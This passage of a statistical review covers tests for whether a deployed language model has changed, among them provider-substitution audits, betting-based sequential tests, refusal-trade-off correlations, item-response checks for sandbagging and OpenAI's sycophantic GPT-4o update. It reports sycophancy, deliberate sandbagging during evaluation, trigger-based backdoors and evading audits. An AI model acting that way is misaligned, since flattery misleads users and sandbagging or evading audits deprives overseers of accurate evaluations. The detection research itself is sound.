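They then tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. To allow for ordinary differences in precision, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from the original's as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

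A large distance did not always mean worse performance. On the HumanEval coding problems, MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between models in a linear fit (R² = 0.392). Some of the exceptions were pairs of models that both failed almost every problem but wrote different wrong answers.

### How reliable is the test?

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, were less successful with the same method. For smaller models, its power to detect quantised versions stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate expected by chance. They used the shuffling procedure, which can have less power than drawing fresh samples from the original model. This may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because Gao and colleagues found the same trends with both procedures.

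For larger models, power was initially better but fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version. This is because the MMD is multiplied by $s^2$ when a provider substitutes a share $s$ of the answers, so substituting 20% leaves 4% of the original distance. An auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect this as to detect full substitution.

Low power to detect quantisation may matter little to an evaluator looking for harmful changes, because the quantised models in the same study scored almost as well as the originals on most benchmarks. For Llama-3 70B, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU was 78.2% before quantisation and 77.8% after. Low power matters more to a customer who has paid for the full model and wants to know if it has been switched.

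Cai and colleagues also warn that honest deployments of the same model can have a large MMD, which would cause false alarms. They cite Gao and colleagues' results for the provider Together.ai, but Together's endpoints passed every test in that audit. (The audit discloses that Liang co-founded Together.) Cai and colleagues' own evidence comes from greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Over 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model. This rules out checking for identical text, but answers can differ in wording and still come from nearly the same distribution.

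But honest deployments differ slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical greedy requests to the model Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which can change with the load on the server. Even such harmless differences could be statistically significant in a large enough sample.

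Karvonen and colleagues suggest estimating the null distribution from a pool of deployments that the auditor considers acceptable, such as the same model on different types of chip. An alarm then means the difference is larger than the normal variation within this pool. Pooling makes the test less sensitive. When they pooled two types of chip for one Qwen model, their test was worse at detecting a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

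### Betting on the next answer

Richter and colleagues take an intermediate approach, choosing a behaviour, such as toxicity, but comparing the whole distribution of its scores instead of the average. Their test is also sequential, so the evaluator can check the result after every prompt and stop as soon as it is conclusive.

Both models answer each prompt, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on how the two scores will differ. A small neural network $\phi$, which learns only from earlier prompts, sets the bet. If $b$ is the old model's score and $b'$ is the new model's, the prompt multiplies the bettor's wealth by

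$$1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b').$$

Suppose the network has learned that the new model is more toxic, and scores harmless answers +0.2 and toxic ones −0.2. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when only the new model's answer is toxic, and by 0.6 when only the old model's is. If the first case occurs on three prompts in four and the second on the rest, the wealth typically passes 20 after about 24 prompts.

The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average, so every bet is fair and the bettor's expected wealth stays at 1, even if the bettor stops on reaching 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, those cases alone would push the expected wealth above 1, which is impossible. The 5% limit therefore applies to the whole sequence of checks, however long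 it is.

Ordinary tests lack this property. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) explains that they are valid only at sample sizes chosen in advance. An evaluator who runs a z-test at the 5% level after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result has a false-positive rate of about 19%.

Richter and colleagues tried to show this in an experiment with three unchanged models, running each test 24 times per model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of scores, gave four false alarms in 72 runs when they repeated it after every batch, while the betting test gave one. Four in 72 is only 5.6%, so the mathematical argument is much stronger evidence than the experiment.

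The test also detected real changes. The researchers removed the safety training from Llama3-8B, Gemma and Mistral in stages and scored the toxicity of their answers. For Llama3-8B, the betting test detected the change even in the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts.

### How much change to tolerate

A developer who deliberately retrains a model already knows that it has changed, so Richter and colleagues let the evaluator set a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The null hypothesis becomes that the distance between the two score distributions is at most $\varepsilon$. This distance is the largest average of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any permitted network could achieve. The test divides the wealth by $e^\varepsilon$ after every prompt, so that a difference within the tolerance yields no expected profit.

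They set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ by measuring how far the scores move under a change they consider acceptable. Changing Llama3-8B's sampling settings, such as its temperature, gave a toxicity distance of 0.0038. Allowing for this tolerance over 1,000 prompts divides the test's wealth by about 45. The test still detected all five versions of the model they had trained on tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and turning code into text. Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached 0.076, the distance to a version trained to refuse less.

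Another experiment used the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt as the tolerance for translation quality. The test distinguished Llama3-8B from the multilingual model Aya-23-8B in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. The worked examples made a bigger difference with larger models, so the tolerance was larger. The larger Aya model's average translation score was about 55% higher than the larger Llama's, but the test detected no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

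The absence of an alarm does not prove that a change is within the tolerance. Richter and colleagues claim that the right bets can make the wealth grow whenever the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. This is true for a tolerance of zero but not in general. Suppose exactly one of the two models gives a toxic answer to each prompt, the new model on 60% of prompts and the old one on 40%, and the network's values must lie between −0.2 and +0.2. The distance is then 0.08. Even the best bets increase the wealth by only about 2% per prompt, which is less than the test deducts for a tolerance of 0.05. The test would probably never raise an alarm, although the change exceeds the tolerance.

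### Several behaviours at once

The betting test extends easily to several behaviours if the evaluator can score all of them on the same prompts. The network then receives a list of scores for each answer and can bet on combinations. In case B, for example, it could learn to detect a rise in both refusals and helpfulness.

Richter and colleagues describe this extension but report no experiments with it. It uses a single tolerance for all the behaviours, so an evaluator cannot allow large changes in answer length and almost none in harmful compliance. To allow separate tolerances, they suggest running one test per behaviour with a Bonferroni correction. With two behaviours, one of the two wealths would have to reach 40.

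The evaluator can use a less strict rule if they only want to know whether any behaviour has exceeded its tolerance. The average of several wealths also has an expected value of at most 1 under the joint null hypothesis, however the behaviours correlate, so the evaluator can raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. Wealths of 30 and 12 would be enough, although neither reaches 40.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) cover more of the output without a betting test. They measure many features of the text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each, and combine the results using the Bonferroni correction or Fisher's method. Fisher's method assumes that the features are independent, which is unlikely when they all come from the same texts.

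*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea with a betting test that lets auditors choose each new prompt based on earlier answers as they search for failures.

### Different or worse?

The main objection to these methods is that, like T², they detect a change without showing whether it is for the worse. The test flagged Aya-23-8B because it translated better than Llama3-8B. If a model started every answer with "Certainly", every later word would shift by one position, and the position-matching kernel could register a large change in otherwise identical answers.

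Greater sensitivity makes this problem worse. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most probable first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so a few short answers are enough to reveal the change. They report that their method costs a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. But the test does not show whether the change comes from a new model, a new chip or a different compiler.

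Such a test is still useful when the model is not supposed to have changed. Chauvin and colleagues cite software faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. An inexpensive test for any difference might have prompted an earlier investigation. Richter and colleagues recommend using their own test for this kind of screening, then running a full evaluation if it detects a difference.

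For a deliberate update, a one-sided question is more useful. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses betting to decide whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. A prompt counts as +1 if only the new model answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does and 0 otherwise. Four one-sided bets test whether the average lies above or below each end of the tolerance range. Accuracy counts as unchanged only after two of these bets show that the average is inside the range, which is the same burden of proof as in a non-inferiority test. The method covers only accuracy, but the same coding would work for refusals.

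Asking whether a model is worse, however, still requires choosing a metric, and whole-output tests require choices too. The tester must pick the kernel, which determines which differences count, and the prompts, which determine which behaviours can appear. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. A whole-output comparison will miss the backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger.

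## How strongly AI behaviours are correlated in practice

In case B, the joint test found strong evidence of a change only because refusals and helpfulness had a sampling correlation of −0.8, an invented value. The best-known published correlations between safety behaviours are calculated across models, with each model as one data point. The published values for over-refusal and harmful compliance alone range from about −0.9 to almost zero.

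### Three panels with a clear trade-off

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models from eight families, the newest from 2024. It measured how often each model refused about 600 toxic prompts and about 1,000 safe prompts that look risky. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe ones. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was 0.89. Claude-2.1 refused 99.8% of the safe prompts and Llama-3.1-70B refused 3%.

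The choice of prompts exaggerates these differences. Cui and colleagues picked the 1,000 safe prompts from a pool of 80,000 because at least three leading models had refused them. Claude-2.1 refused 73% of the full pool.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated new prompts for 24 models, including GPT-5 and Claude-4.5, and found a rank correlation of 0.84 between safety on harmful prompts and over-refusal on benign ones. It also favoured prompts that separate models well, but used other models to choose them. The trade-off has exceptions. Qwen3.5-27B was safe on 99.1% of harmful prompts and refused 16.1% of benign ones, while Claude-4.5 was safe on 93.2% and refused only 3.2%.

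The largest panel is that of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and fitted an item-response model, a method from human testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question together. The probability that model $m$ gives the rewarded response to prompt $j$ is

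$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the prompt separates models above that difficulty from models below it. On harmful prompts, "ability" mostly means refusing.

The correlation of −0.67 to −0.77 mentioned earlier comes from this study. It relates refusals on only two of the five harm-refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, to answering the hard safe prompts from OR-Bench. It also includes only the 134 of the 192 models that had a valid score for every prompt.

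### An audit that found almost no correlation

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that over-refusal and harmful compliance are "nearly uncorrelated" across 21 open-weight models, with a correlation of −0.032. It concludes that a model's refusal rate is essentially no use for predicting how the model handles harmful requests.

Twenty-one models are too few for such a firm conclusion. A rough 95% interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ independent models is

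$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right),$$

which here runs from −0.46 to +0.41. The table puts the four studies on the same footing by reversing signs where necessary, so that a negative number always means that models which over-refuse more comply less with harmful requests.

| Panel | Models | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 | −0.89 | −0.95 to −0.78 |
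| Deniz and colleagues | 24 | −0.84 | −0.93 to −0.65 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | −0.67 to −0.77 | −0.83 to −0.56 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | −0.03 | −0.46 to +0.41 |

All these intervals are too narrow, because models from one developer resemble each other and are not independent draws. Still, the audit's interval does not overlap with the others, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

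Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter Indian model, accounts for much of the gap. The audit's published rates for OR-Bench reproduce the correlation of −0.032 if Llama-3.3-70B, which was also the main judge, is left out. Among the remaining 21 models, Airavata refused 40.7% of benign prompts, while no other model refused more than 11.2%. Airavata also gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and without it the correlation is −0.40. The rank correlation, which limits the influence of such outliers, is −0.31 with Airavata included, which indicates a weak trade-off rather than independence.

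Al Hasan and Biswas also used all 80,000 of OR-Bench's safe prompts instead of only the 1,000 hard ones, so most of the models they tested had similarly low over-refusal rates.

The studies also differ in what they count as harmful compliance. Cui and colleagues counted refusals, so any answer to a toxic prompt counted against the model. Al Hasan and Biswas counted only answers with unsafe content, so a model could do well by answering such a prompt harmlessly. Giving credit for safe answers can weaken the trade-off, but it can't explain all of the difference in results, because Deniz and colleagues also did this and still found a correlation of 0.84.

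Unreliable judging pulls correlations towards zero. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. If these figures measure reliability, a true correlation of −0.89 would appear as

$$-0.89 \times \sqrt{0.990 \times 0.356} \approx -0.53 .$$

The main judge may be more reliable than that. Al Hasan and Biswas report that a human checked 50 XSTest responses on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with the main judge on 47 and the other judge on 41. But those counts can't both be right, since at most one judge can match the human on each response. The reported disagreements also conflict with the paper's table, which shows perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest.

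### Strictness and discernment

The same audit contains better evidence that the correlation depends on the prompts. It includes two other benchmarks with both benign and toxic prompts, XSTest and ToxiGen (a large set of statements about demographic groups). The correlation computed from the published rates of the same 21 models differs greatly across the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance |
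|---|---|
| XSTest | −0.31 |
| OR-Bench | −0.03 |
| ToxiGen | +0.72 |

On ToxiGen, the models that refused more benign prompts also produced more unsafe content. Airavata did worst on both measures, but the correlation is still +0.43 without it.

A simple model can account for all three signs. Suppose models differ in strictness $t$, their general readiness to refuse, and in discernment $s$, their skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Strictness raises over-refusal and lowers harmful compliance, while discernment lowers both:

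$$\text{over-refusal} = t - s, \qquad \text{harmful compliance} = -t - s .$$

If strictness and discernment are uncorrelated across models, then

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)-\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(t)} .$$

The correlation is −0.89 when strictness varies about 17 times as much as discernment, zero when the two vary equally, and +0.72 when discernment varies about six times as much as strictness. Real refusal rates can't fall below zero and won't follow these equations exactly. But the equations show why two sound studies can disagree, since each measures the correlation in its own mix of models and prompts.

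This would fit the audit's choice of models. Seventeen of its 21 models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and several are regional models with little apparent safety training, so discernment probably varies a lot. But size alone can't explain the result, because the item-response panel also includes many small models and shows a clear trade-off. The trade-off may appear there because the panel's hard benign prompts bring out differences in strictness.

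### A correlation that disappeared

An even smaller panel can show a trade-off where none exists. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, while AgentHarm tests whether the model itself will carry out harmful tasks.

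With 18 models, the rank correlation between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was +0.02. With seven models, it had been −0.64, and it had looked as if models that resisted harmful tasks were also too suspicious of harmless behaviour, much like over-refusal.

The correlation of −0.64 over seven models has an approximate confidence interval of −0.94 to +0.22, so the first result did not rule out zero. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as would be expected if the scores were unrelated.

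The larger panel does not establish independence either. Leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. AgentHarm's safety score also rises whenever a model completes less of a harmful task, whether it refuses or fails. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, but classified only 4% of harmless records as harmless.

Benchmarks that measure nearly the same behaviour correlated more strongly. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with scores on a test of harmful answers under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Even this estimate was imprecise, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when Wang and colleagues resampled developers.

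### How many behaviours are there?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to check whether all safety metrics reflect a single underlying property, in which case evaluators could average them and would hardly need a joint test. This method finds a few hidden variables that reproduce the correlations among many measured ones. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

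Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65. The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker than the evidence against a single factor. When the researchers fitted a model directly to the individual responses, two factors scored best on one standard criterion, and they treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The factors are patterns across models, so they don't show that training will change truthfulness and refusal strictness independently in any particular model.

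The direction of each metric matters a great deal when evaluators average them. The average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench's hard prompts combines two scores that reward refusal with one that rewards answering. Twenty-five well-chosen prompts reproduced the ranking of models on this average with a correlation of 0.79. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench score, so that all three rewarded strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is a better measure of strictness but not of safety, because it counts over-refusal as a merit.

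Deniz and colleagues found a more complete cancellation in a published safety score that averages nine tests. The score's ranking of models was almost uncorrelated with the ranking on the team's new harmful prompts (Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, was −0.016). The average of the seven refusal tests had a correlation of 0.67 with the ranking on the new prompts, and the average of the two tests that scan outputs for harmful language had a correlation of −0.12.

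Their explanation is that models that often refuse produce little text for the scanners to assess. But harmless text ought to pass such a scan, so the negative correlations may have more to do with how the two tests are scored. Either way, a reader of the combined score would have learned almost nothing about how the models respond to new harmful requests.

### Checking one model against the pattern

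An item-response model can also test whether a single model's answers make sense together. It predicts how likely the model is to pass each prompt, given its estimated ability. With $x_j = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a fail, the log-likelihood of the whole set of answers is

$$\ell = \sum_j \left[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\right].$$

A person-fit statistic takes the difference between $\ell$ and its expected value and divides it by the standard deviation of $\ell$. The result is low if a model fails easy prompts and passes hard ones, even when its total score is ordinary.

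Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during an evaluation. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models were told to be cautious on every prompt, some only in their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The cut-off flagged 10% of unaltered models.

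| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 90% |
| Trigger phrase only | 97% |
| Every prompt | 35% |

The first test misses most uniform caution because such caution looks like the ordinary behaviour of a stricter model. A second test, which compares the model's ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of those cases. Together the two tests detected 94% to 97% of each kind. The combination flags a model if either test does, so its false-positive rate is at least 10%. The models were following instructions, and a model trained to evade the audit could be harder to catch.

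Models with similar scores can behave very differently. A 40-prompt test could not distinguish 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on any of the eight benchmarks, yet those pairs differed on a median of 1,052 out of about 5,000 prompts. No joint or separate test on the average scores would detect a switch between the two models in such a pair, but a prompt-by-prompt comparison would.

### What happens when someone changes a model

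An evaluator comparing an old and a new version of a model cares more about which behaviours change together when a developer alters one of them than about how models differ in general. The sampling unit for measuring these correlations is therefore the alteration.

Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking four models to be both helpful and safe. All four then refused more toxic prompts and more safe ones, but in very different proportions. GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on safe ones, while Mistral-large's rose by about 20 and 10. Each extra percentage point of refused toxic prompts therefore came with about 1.6 points of over-refusal in GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.5 in Mistral-large. Most of the jailbreak defences they tested also increased refusals of safe prompts.

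From one release to the next, refusals of safe and toxic prompts usually rose or fell together. Between the first and last tested versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals of hard safe prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the model also answered more toxic prompts. Newer Gemini models refused more of both. GPT-4 was an exception, because it refused more toxic prompts than the last GPT-3.5-turbo while refusing a similarly low share of safe ones.

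These comparisons are better evidence about the next update than a correlation across unrelated models, but there are few of them. Releases also differ in much more than safety training. The system prompts came from the researchers, who were looking for a trade-off and tested for it with prompts chosen to reveal one.

### From models to prompts

None of these correlations can replace the sampling correlation in a T² for two fixed models, and using one can change the conclusion. Suppose a new model refuses harmful prompts more often and answers benign ones more often, each with a $z$ of +1.2. If the two behaviours are measured on separate prompt sets, the sampling correlation is zero and the correct T² is 2.88, with a p-value of 0.24. An evaluator who instead uses −0.72, the middle of the item-response range, gets a T² of 10.3 and a p-value of 0.006. When the models do not differ, this error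 raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 22%.

Evaluators can legitimately use the across-model evidence to choose a direction to test before seeing the data. An evaluator who expects an update to make a model stricter can plan to add the standardised changes in refusals of harmful and of benign prompts. If both rise with a $z$ of 1.8, the sum has a $z$ of 2.55 and a p-value of 0.011, compared with 0.039 for T². The evaluator takes only the weights from other models and still estimates the standard error from their own prompts. If the update instead makes the model better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones, the two changes have opposite signs and the sum can miss the improvement.

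The missing sampling correlations are easy to measure. An evaluator can score both models' answers to the same prompts on every metric, then compute the correlation from the paired differences. With 400 prompts, an estimate of −0.8 has a rough 95% interval of −0.83 to −0.76. The interval formula assumes roughly normal data, so for refusals a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts would be safer. Across 21 models, the interval around the same estimate would be −0.92 to −0.56.

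Existing data sets are almost enough to show how much the sampling correlation between two behaviours varies across pairs of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released answers from all their models, but each benchmark scores an answer in only one way. If a second judge rated the answers to OR-Bench's safe prompts for helpfulness, evaluators could calculate the sampling correlation between helpfulness and refusal for thousands of pairs of models. They could then use the variation to plan their sample sizes.

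Collecting repeated answers to each prompt would show how much of the correlation comes from the prompts and how much from randomness in the models' answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same services again, still at a temperature of zero. The scores changed on a median of 2.8% of prompts on one benchmark and 25% on another, whose judge is sensitive to small differences in wording.

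A claim about a training recipe needs several training runs of both the old and new recipes, all scored on the same metrics, which makes the data more expensive. Even with ten independent runs, an estimated correlation of −0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.95 to −0.34.

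## Which failures each test catches and misses

A test that detects one kind of change well can miss another almost entirely, even if the evaluator has estimated every correlation correctly. Six kinds of change are enough to show where the tests differ.

### Many small shifts

If an update makes a model slightly worse at everything, the best test is an equal-weight sum of metrics coded in the same direction. Corrected separate tests are usually weak in this case, and T² is strong only if the errors are not highly correlated.

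A test that allows a tolerance can also miss shifts smaller than that tolerance. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measures how further training changes a model's mathematics, truthfulness, refusals and several other behaviours. It applies Holm's correction across metrics and also runs equivalence tests, which check whether a change is smaller than 5 percentage points in either direction.

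Suppose that ten benchmarks with uncorrelated errors each fall by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. Every benchmark passes a 5-point equivalence test, even after a Bonferroni correction, and no separate test for a fall is significant after correction. But the equal-weight sum has a $z$ of −6.3, and T² is 40, well above its cut-off of 18.3. All ten equivalence results are correct, but a reader who only counts passes will miss the broad decline.

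Real data can produce a similar disagreement. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* uses a game in which AI agents can warn one another about unsafe options, and one experiment compares signed warnings with anonymous ones. If the models' errors are unrelated, the joint test on all 78 differences gives a p-value below 0.0001, while a test on the largest single difference, 22 percentage points, gives 0.25.

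### Movement against the usual pattern

Only T² detected the change in case B, where refusals and helpfulness rose together. An evaluator who anticipates such a change can also find it with a separate test, by adding a metric for it. The covariance predicts how much each prompt's helpfulness should change, given the change in refusals. Subtracting this prediction leaves an adjusted helpfulness difference, with

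$$z_{\text{adj}} = \frac{z_H - \rho z_R}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} = \frac{1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.2}{0.6} = 3.6$$

and a p-value of 0.0003. This result is easier to interpret than T² because it has a direction: the new model is more helpful than its refusals would suggest. In case A, the adjusted $z$ is only −0.8, so the extra refusals account for most of the fall in helpfulness.

The two approaches are closely related. With two metrics,

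$$T^2 = z_R^2 + z_{\text{adj}}^2 ,$$

which gives 1.44 + 12.96 = 14.4 in case B, as before. T² therefore contains the adjusted test, but it also includes the test on refusals and has a higher cut-off to allow for both.

Before treating such a result as an improvement, an evaluator should check how the judge rates refusals. If the new model refuses more often but adds friendly general advice, the judge might rate its refusals as more helpful. Refusal rates and helpfulness scores would then both rise, and T² would correctly detect a difference, but users would still not get the answers they wanted.

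### A trade that a composite hides

The equal-weight sum was zero in the earlier example of a more permissive model, where over-refusal fell ($z = -3$) and harmful compliance rose ($z = +3$). T² and separate tests both detect this change easily. With separate prompt sets, T² is 18 ($p = 0.0001$), and each separate test gives $p = 0.003$. The separate tests are more useful here because they show that harmful compliance got worse.

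Averaging across models can hide changes in the same way. In the experiment with signed warnings, the share of unsafe choices fell by 20 percentage points for one small Qwen model and rose by 12 for OLMo-7B. The published changes average +0.4 points across all 13 models. Three replicates per model are too few to establish any of the individual changes, but an average near zero is poor evidence that the warnings' signatures made no difference.

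A single metric averages over prompts, so it can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose half of a benign prompt set concerns medicine and half concerns computer security. If refusals rise by 5 points on the medical prompts and fall by 5 on the others, the overall refusal rate stays the same. Neither a separate test nor T² can detect this change from the overall rate. Splitting the metric by topic reveals it, but adds more tests to correct for.

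### One severe regression among stable metrics

Separate tests work best when only one metric changes. Suppose an evaluator tracks 20 metrics and only harmful compliance changes. On 1,000 harmful prompts, the old model complies with 10 and the new one with 28. If 22 of the 28 are new failures and 4 of the old failures have disappeared, $z$ is 3.55. The p-value is 0.0004, or 0.008 after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

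With 20 metrics, T² must exceed 31.4 to be significant. Harmful compliance has a $z$ of 3.55, which contributes 12.6. If the other 19 metrics are stable and uncorrelated, they add at least the remaining 18.8 by chance slightly less than half the time. In an equal-weight sum of all 20 metrics, the $z$ shrinks to about 0.8. T² is more likely to be significant if the stable metrics correlate with harmful compliance.

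A severe failure can also be too rare for any of these tests to detect. If the new model gives usable weapon instructions on 3 of 1,000 prompts and the old model never does, an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.25. The evaluator should still read those three answers, because even one shows that the model can fail in this way.

### Changed dependence, unchanged averages

Some changes affect how behaviours combine without affecting any behaviour's average. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A judge marks each answer as helpful or not and as safe or unsafe.

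| Answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe | 650 | 500 |
| Helpful and unsafe | 50 | 200 |
| Unhelpful and safe | 150 | 300 |
| Unhelpful and unsafe | 150 | 0 |
| All helpful answers | 700 | 700 |
| All unsafe answers | 200 | 200 |

Both models are helpful on 700 prompts and unsafe on 200, so the average difference on each metric is zero. The separate tests therefore detect no difference, T² is zero, and so is the difference in any weighted sum of the two metrics. Yet the new model is probably more dangerous, because all of its unsafe answers are helpful to the person asking, compared with only a quarter of the old model's.

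T² misses this even though it uses the covariance between the metrics. It uses the covariance only to judge how surprising the average differences are and never tests whether the relationship between the behaviours has changed. If $H$ is 1 for a helpful answer and $U$ is 1 for an unsafe one, then

$$P(\text{helpful and unsafe}) = P(H)\,P(U) + \mathrm{Cov}(H,U).$$

The first term is 0.14 for both models. Adding the covariance, which is −0.09 for the old model and +0.06 for the new one, gives the 5% and 20% in the table. The correlation between helpfulness and unsafety is −0.49 across the old model's answers and +0.33 across the new model's.

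Counting "helpful and safe" as its own metric catches this failure, because the share of answers that are both falls from 65% to 50%. The exact standard error depends on which prompts changed, but $z$ is at least 5.2 in size whichever they were. Adding this metric to the joint test also catches the failure. T² can never be smaller than the square of any one $z$, so it would be at least 27, far above the cut-off of 7.8 for three metrics.

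The two averages only loosely limit how many answers are both helpful and safe. If 70% of answers are helpful and 80% are safe, the share that are both can be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The new model is at the bottom of that range. The share that are both can fall even when both averages improve. For example, a model with 75% helpful and 83% safe answers might be both on only 58% of prompts.

To calculate the combined metric, the evaluator must score both properties on the same answer, which is impossible if the suite measures helpfulness on benign prompts and safety on harmful ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that scores both on the same answer. The method's reward penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and also rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safe alternative. The paper reports that the method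 improved both safety and helpfulness on dual-use prompts, based on a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier model o3.

Scoring severity could also reveal the change in the table. Detailed unsafe instructions usually deserve a higher severity score than an unsafe answer nobody could use, so average severity would probably rise even though the number of unsafe answers did not.

However, evaluators can't add every combination. Ten metrics have 45 pairs, and testing them all would need a much stricter correction. It makes more sense to choose the few combinations that describe a recognisable failure, such as an answer that is both confident and false. Alternatively, the multi-behaviour version of the betting test can learn to bet on a combination that nobody chose in advance.

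### A behaviour nobody measured

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how it passed OpenAI's review.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user results and later called that decision wrong.

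Better statistics on the same metrics would probably not have prevented this. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledges can favour agreeable answers. A non-inferiority test on those ratings could therefore become easier to pass as the model became more sycophantic. T² might have detected an unusual combination, such as higher approval without better answers, but the account doesn't include the figures needed to check this.

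A whole-output comparison would almost certainly have found a difference, but this would have been unsurprising because OpenAI had changed the model deliberately, and its regular updates focused on personality and helpfulness. It was harder to notice which difference mattered.

The account also shows a limit of testing changes one at a time. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they may have weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Only tests of the combined model can detect an interaction like this, and they still need a metric or a person able to recognise the problem.

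Once somebody has named a failure, it becomes an ordinary metric. OpenAI added sycophancy to its release evaluations and also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B results look good. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tries to automate the naming. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the prompts into two separate sets. A language model reads pairs of answers from the first set, one from each of the two models, and describes a systematic difference in words.
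2. A second process scores answers from the other set for the described behaviour, without knowing which model wrote them.
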